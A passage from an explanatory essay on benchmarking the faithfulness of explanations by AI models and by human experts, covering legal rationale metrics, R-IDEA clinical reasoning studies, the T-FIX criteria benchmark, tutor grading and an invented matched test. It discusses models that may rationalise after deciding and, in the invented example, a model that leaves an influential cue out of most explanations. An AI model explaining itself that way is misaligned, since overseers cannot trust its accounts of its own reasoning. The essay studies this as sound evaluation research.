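sufficiency = (p_passages − p_blank) / (p_full − p_blank)

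comprehensiveness = (p_full − p_rest) / (p_full − p_blank)

where each p is the model's confidence in its original prediction. Suppose a man complains that his appeal took nine years. The model is 90% confident of a violation after reading the whole case and 50% confident with a blank page. If it is 80% confident after reading only the sentence about the nine years, sufficiency is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. If it is still 70% confident without that sentence, comprehensiveness is 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50. The second figure might be lower because the file mentions the delay again elsewhere.

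MaRC scored 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for passages chosen at random. ISR scored 0.62 for comprehensiveness but only 0.28 for sufficiency. Each method did well on the qualities it searches for, which makes the scores less impressive. When the model read only MaRC's passages, its F1 score fell to 0.58, not far above the 0.51 it reached with random ones.

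A legal expert then read the passages from ten cases, without the rest of the text, and judged whether they supported a violation and were enough to establish one. MaRC's passages failed on both counts in seven cases and ISR's in nine. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based" or part of a date. A second expert had marked passages in the same cases by hand, mostly whole paragraphs covering the events in order. These passages were shorter in total than MaRC's, and the first expert judged them sufficient far more often.

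The extracted passages may still be faithful despite this mismatch. LEGAL-BERT may have relied on fragments that mean nothing to a lawyer, in which case the model is at fault and the explanation has exposed the problem. Training the system to highlight the lawyer's paragraphs instead would improve the match but hide the problem.

The answer key also has a weakness, because the expert who marked the passages already knew that the court had found a violation, and of which article, and looked for facts that supported this result. Her markings are therefore a justification in the strict sense and don't show how the judges decided, or how she would have decided herself. The study is small, with ten cases and one expert to judge them. Namazov and colleagues tried replacing her with three openly available language models, but the models' agreement with her was at best fair.

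Even on much easier tasks, one explanation can agree with people more than another does without being clearly more faithful. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, asked four language models whether film reviews were positive or negative and which words supported the answer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the words chosen by three of the models agreed with people's markings of English reviews at 0.53 to 0.60. A technique that traces the answer back through the network's calculations picked out quite different words, and their agreement with people's markings was mostly near zero. But when Brandl and Eberle hid the words from each source, the model's confidence fell by broadly similar amounts. Using people's markings as an answer key would have ranked the two kinds of explanation far apart,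 although neither was clearly more faithful.

Experts also disagree about what belongs in the answer key. Two fingerprint examiners can correctly identify the same print from partly different minutiae, so a benchmark built on one examiner's markings would count some of the other's as errors. An answer key works best for checking whether a system found a fact that everyone agrees is decisive, such as an allergy that rules out a drug.

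### Human performance as the score to beat

Medical researchers often grade written reasoning on the Revised-IDEA (R-IDEA) scale. It gives a total of up to ten points for a summary that interprets the case, a list of possible diagnoses, an explanation of the leading one, and an explanation of the alternatives.

*Clinical Reasoning of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Compared With Physicians* (2024), by Stephanie Cabral and colleagues, used the scale to compare GPT-4 with 21 attending physicians, who are fully qualified, and 18 residents, who are still training in their specialty. According to Mitchell (2024), in *Chatbot Outperformed Physicians in Clinical Reasoning in Head-To-Head Study*, each doctor worked through one of 20 simulated cases in four stages, from the patient's first complaint to the test results, and justified a list of diagnoses at every stage. GPT-4 received the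 same instructions and did all 20 cases. MDedge's *AI Surpasses Harvard Docs on Clinical Reasoning Test* gives these results:

| | GPT-4 | Attending physicians | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median R-IDEA score | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Responses with incorrect reasoning | 13.8% | 12.5% | 2.8% |

The residents had the lowest scores and made by far the fewest errors. Length may partly explain their low scores. Daniel Restrepo, a co-author, says in Mass General Brigham's *Head-to-Head Comparisons of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Internal Medicine Physicians* that the scale "rewarded verbosity" and that GPT-4 simply wrote more. He adds that experts in clinical reasoning tend to mention fewer but more important features of a case. A benchmark that treats the highest score as the best explanation would discourage a system from explaining cases as these experts do.

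OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, has since outscored GPT-4 on the same 20 cases. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) report that it got a perfect R-IDEA score on 78 of 80 responses, compared with 47 of 80 for GPT-4, 28 of 80 for attending physicians and 16 of 72 for residents. *Clinical Reasoning and Knowledge Assessment of Rheumatology Residents Compared to AI Models* (2024), a smaller comparison, reports median scores of 7.0 for residents, 7.5 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for a version of GPT-4 with extra training.

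o1-preview got 78 perfect scores out of 80, so the scale can barely distinguish it from anything better. Brodeur and colleagues found no significant advantage for o1-preview in listing the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. They also took the doctors' scores from the 2024 study instead of testing new doctors alongside the model, so differences between the two sets of graders could explain part of the gap.

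The critique *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* (allenlimd, 2026) raises the problem of length again, mainly about another test in the same paper. On questions about managing patients, o1-preview scored 89% and doctors with their usual resources scored 34%. One of those questions awards 19 points across 22 items for investigating a patient's weight loss. It takes nothing off for unnecessary or wrong tests, so a system that orders everything will score well and a doctor who orders only the four tests she needs cannot.

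A scale that graded only the text would not measure faithfulness, even if it handled length properly. A resident who recognised pneumonia at a glance, then wrote a tidy account of the fever, the cough and the X-ray, could get full marks. *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability* (2024) found that GPT-4 was about equally accurate whichever style of medical reasoning the researchers asked for. One of the paper's three possible explanations is that GPT-4, like the resident, reached its diagnosis first and then put it into the requested format.

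R-IDEA remains useful for its original purpose, assessing how well doctors document their reasoning. *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation* (2025), for example, applies it to the admission notes of residents at two institutions, who often get little feedback. A colleague who takes over a patient needs a clear note whether or not it faithfully records the writer's thinking.

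### Expert judgment as a source of criteria

Experts can also say what a good explanation should contain, without writing one for every case. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for seven tasks. For each task, an OpenAI research tool searched the literature and drafted a list of criteria. Experts in the field then deleted wrong criteria, added missing ones, and revised the list until they were satisfied. One criterion for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is that being over 65 makes rapid deterioration more likely.

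Another language model, GPT-5-mini, scores each explanation. It splits the explanation into single claims and sets aside any that the patient's data do not support or that don't help explain the prediction. It groups the remaining claims by criterion and rates each group as matching its criterion completely (1 point), partially (0.5) or not at all (0). Each remaining claim receives the best score of any group it belongs to, and those set aside receive 0. The explanation's score is the average over all its claims.

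Suppose a model predicts sepsis and gives four reasons. The patient is 72 (1 point), his blood pressure is "not ideal" (0.5), he seems withdrawn (0), and he is likely to develop sepsis (0, because this only repeats the prediction). The score is the average, 1.5 / 4 = 0.375. If the model had mentioned only his age, it would have scored 1. Unlike R-IDEA, which rewards long answers, T-FIX can reward leaving things out, because an explanation loses no points for omitting an important criterion.

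Havaldar and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 100 examples of each task. The table shows the lowest and highest average scores when the models received no special instructions on how to reason.

| Task | What the experts look for | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising emotion in online comments | Tone, praise, blame, relief | 0.87–0.92 |
| Rating politeness in four languages | Apologies, honorifics, indirectness | 0.83–0.89 |
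| Estimating properties of the universe from maps of its mass | Clusters, voids, filaments | 0.74–0.90 |
| Classifying exploding stars and similar objects | How brightness changes over time | 0.63–0.89 |
| Finding safe places to cut in gallbladder surgery | Precise identification of the anatomy | 0.54–0.76 |
| Predicting cardiac arrest | Particular changes in the heart tracing | 0.32–0.68 |
| Predicting sepsis | Age, vital signs, lactate in the blood | 0.36–0.56 |

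The models' explanations were closest to the experts' criteria in psychology and furthest from them in medicine. No model was best throughout. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest score on sepsis and one of the two lowest on cardiac arrest. Asking models to question their own reasoning, or to break the task into smaller questions, generally did not help.

Scores were mostly unrelated to whether the model's answer was correct. Havaldar and colleagues take this as a sign that today's best models do not rely on expert reasoning. Their method can't establish that, because they scored what the models wrote, and a model's explanation may omit a patient's age when the model relied on it or mention it when the model did not. They themselves distinguish agreement with experts from faithfulness.

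Experts who draw up criteria describe what should influence a judgment, which may differ from what does influence it. The Plymouth GPs, for example, greatly overstated the influence of family history. A list of criteria for prescribing would surely include family history, so the scoring would reward the GPs for citing it. To find out what does influence experts' judgments, researchers would have to estimate weights from the experts' own decisions, and could then add those weights to the list.

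The validation of T-FIX was also fairly limited. Each task had only a few experts. Doctoral students in machine learning, whom the experts had trained, checked the scoring in detail for 35 explanations. Swapping GPT-5-mini for two other models left the rankings much the same.

### Testing the human explanations as well

In *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026) tried to test how faithfully teachers explain their marking. They collected 400 gradings from ten experienced tutors, covering 100 stories by secondary school students. The tutors gave marks on ten criteria, such as plot, characters and accuracy, for a total out of 40. They also wrote comments and highlighted passages as evidence for particular criteria.

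Talsania and colleagues built a formula that reconstructs a score from the explanation, then removed parts of the explanation to see how the score changed. Among the criteria, removing description lowered the reconstructed score by an average of 34% and removing depth of theme lowered it by 23%, but removing the opening, ending or plot lowered it by less than 1%. Removing highlighted passages had almost no effect. The researchers conclude that tutors may choose passages mainly to justify marks they have already decided on.

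Their conclusion may be true, but the formula would produce this result whatever the tutors were thinking. For each criterion, it takes the tutor's mark as a share of the maximum and averages this share over the highlighted passages. If a tutor gives 3 out of 4 for characters and highlights three passages, the formula averages three values of 0.75. Removing one passage leaves two values of 0.75, so the average stays the same. The score can change only if every passage for that criterion is removed.

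The importance of the criteria is also partly built in, because the tutors' totals are sums of their marks on those criteria. Talsania and colleagues acknowledge that they kept the tutors' scores fixed and did not test what caused the marks. No tutor regraded a story with a highlighted passage rewritten. The data are also in some doubt, because the figures for one analysis imply 183 gradings of 50 stories. That analysis attributes about 7% of the variation in scores to which tutor did the grading, so the answer key depends partly on the choice of tutors.

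A real removal test would be easy to run. If a tutor highlights flat dialogue as the reason for a low mark on characters, researchers could replace it with livelier dialogue and give the story to tutors who have not seen it. If marks for characters don't rise, the dialogue was probably not the reason. Because the tutors are new, the test would apply to tutors in general, as the war-crimes appeal did to judges.

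### A worked example of a matched test

In a fairer benchmark, people and a model would receive the same cases, give the same kind of explanation, and be scored the same way. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Forty physicians and one model each rate how likely they would be to prescribe a heart drug to each of 120 made-up patients. Five cues vary at random, as does whether the file includes a note saying that a colleague who has never met the patient would prescribe the drug. The physicians and the model aren't told in advance that they will be asked about their reasons, and they get no practice at describing themselves.

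After some of the cases, each participant explains the rating to the patient in no more than 80 words, so that nobody can gain by writing more. At the end, each participant divides 100 points among the five cues to show how much each one mattered. The researchers estimate the actual weights from the ratings, as in the Plymouth study, and convert their sizes to the same scale. They ignore direction, because everyone knows that high cholesterol counts in favour of treatment. The results for a typical physician and the model are:

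| Cue | Physician: stated | Physician: estimated | Model: stated | Model: estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol | 30 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Age | 15 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Diabetes | 20 | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| Smoking | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Family history | 25 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

*Agreement.* The correlation between stated and estimated weights is 0.65 for the physician and 0.97 for the model. Part of this gap may come from the physician's inconsistency, which makes her estimated weights less precise. Researchers can correct for this by estimating her weights separately from two halves of the cases and measuring how well the two sets match. If the reliability of her estimated weights is 0.81, the corrected correlation is 0.65 / √0.81 ≈ 0.72, still well below the model's.

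Researchers can also test how much of her apparent self-knowledge is general medical knowledge by asking other physicians, who have not seen her ratings, to guess how a typical colleague weighs the five cues. If their guesses correlate with her estimated weights at 0.60, general medical knowledge could account for most of it. Researchers should run the same check on the model.

*Unmentioned influences.* The colleague's note raises the average rating by eight points for both the physicians and the model. When the note is in the file, the physicians mention it in 30% of their explanations and the model in 10%. Neither rate needs to be 100%, since the note may not have changed every patient's rating. But its average effect was the same for both, so the physicians disclosed its influence more often.

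*Audience understanding.* Patients read the explanations without knowing who wrote them and say which cue the writer considered most important. Their answers match the writer's stated weights 70% of the time for physicians and 85% for the model. This tests only whether patients understood the explanation, not whether it was true.

*Calibration.* This part needs 100 real patient records with known outcomes, because made-up patients have none. Participants estimate each patient's chance of having heart disease. Suppose the physicians give 50 patients a 20% chance and 15 of them (30%) have the disease, then give the other 50 an 80% chance and 30 of them (60%) have it. Their estimates are off by 10 and 20 points, an average of 15. The model gives the same two estimates to groups of 50 in which 11 patients (22%) and 35 patients (70%) have the disease, so its estimates are off by 2 and 10 points,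 an average of 6.

| Measure | Physicians | Model | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of stated and estimated weights | 0.65 | 0.97 | Model |
| Explanations that mention the colleague's note | 30% | 10% | Physicians |
| Patients who identify the writer's main reason | 70% | 85% | Model |
| Average gap between estimated and actual risk | 15 points | 6 points | Model |

The model describes almost perfectly how it uses the five cues but usually leaves out the note, which was not on the list of cues. Its explanations would therefore look excellent on a benchmark that tested only the stated weights, but worse than the physicians' on one that tested only for hidden influences.

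Averaging the four results would put the model clearly ahead, which may be the wrong answer for a particular hospital. If the hospital wants to help patients understand their treatment, the model's lead in the third row is a good reason to use it. If it wants to find out why its doctors are prescribing too much of the drug, the second row matters most. A reviewer reading the model's explanations would see sound reasons about cholesterol and age but rarely learn that a stranger's opinion had raised the ratings.

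The hospital should also look at the spread among the 40 physicians, because a model that matches their average may still explain itself worse than 15 of them. "As good as a physician" could mean as good as the average one, the best one, or the one the patient would otherwise see. The hospital would need to repeat the test with each new model. That is fairly easy, because a computer can generate new patients in seconds, and new patients cannot already be in a model's training data.
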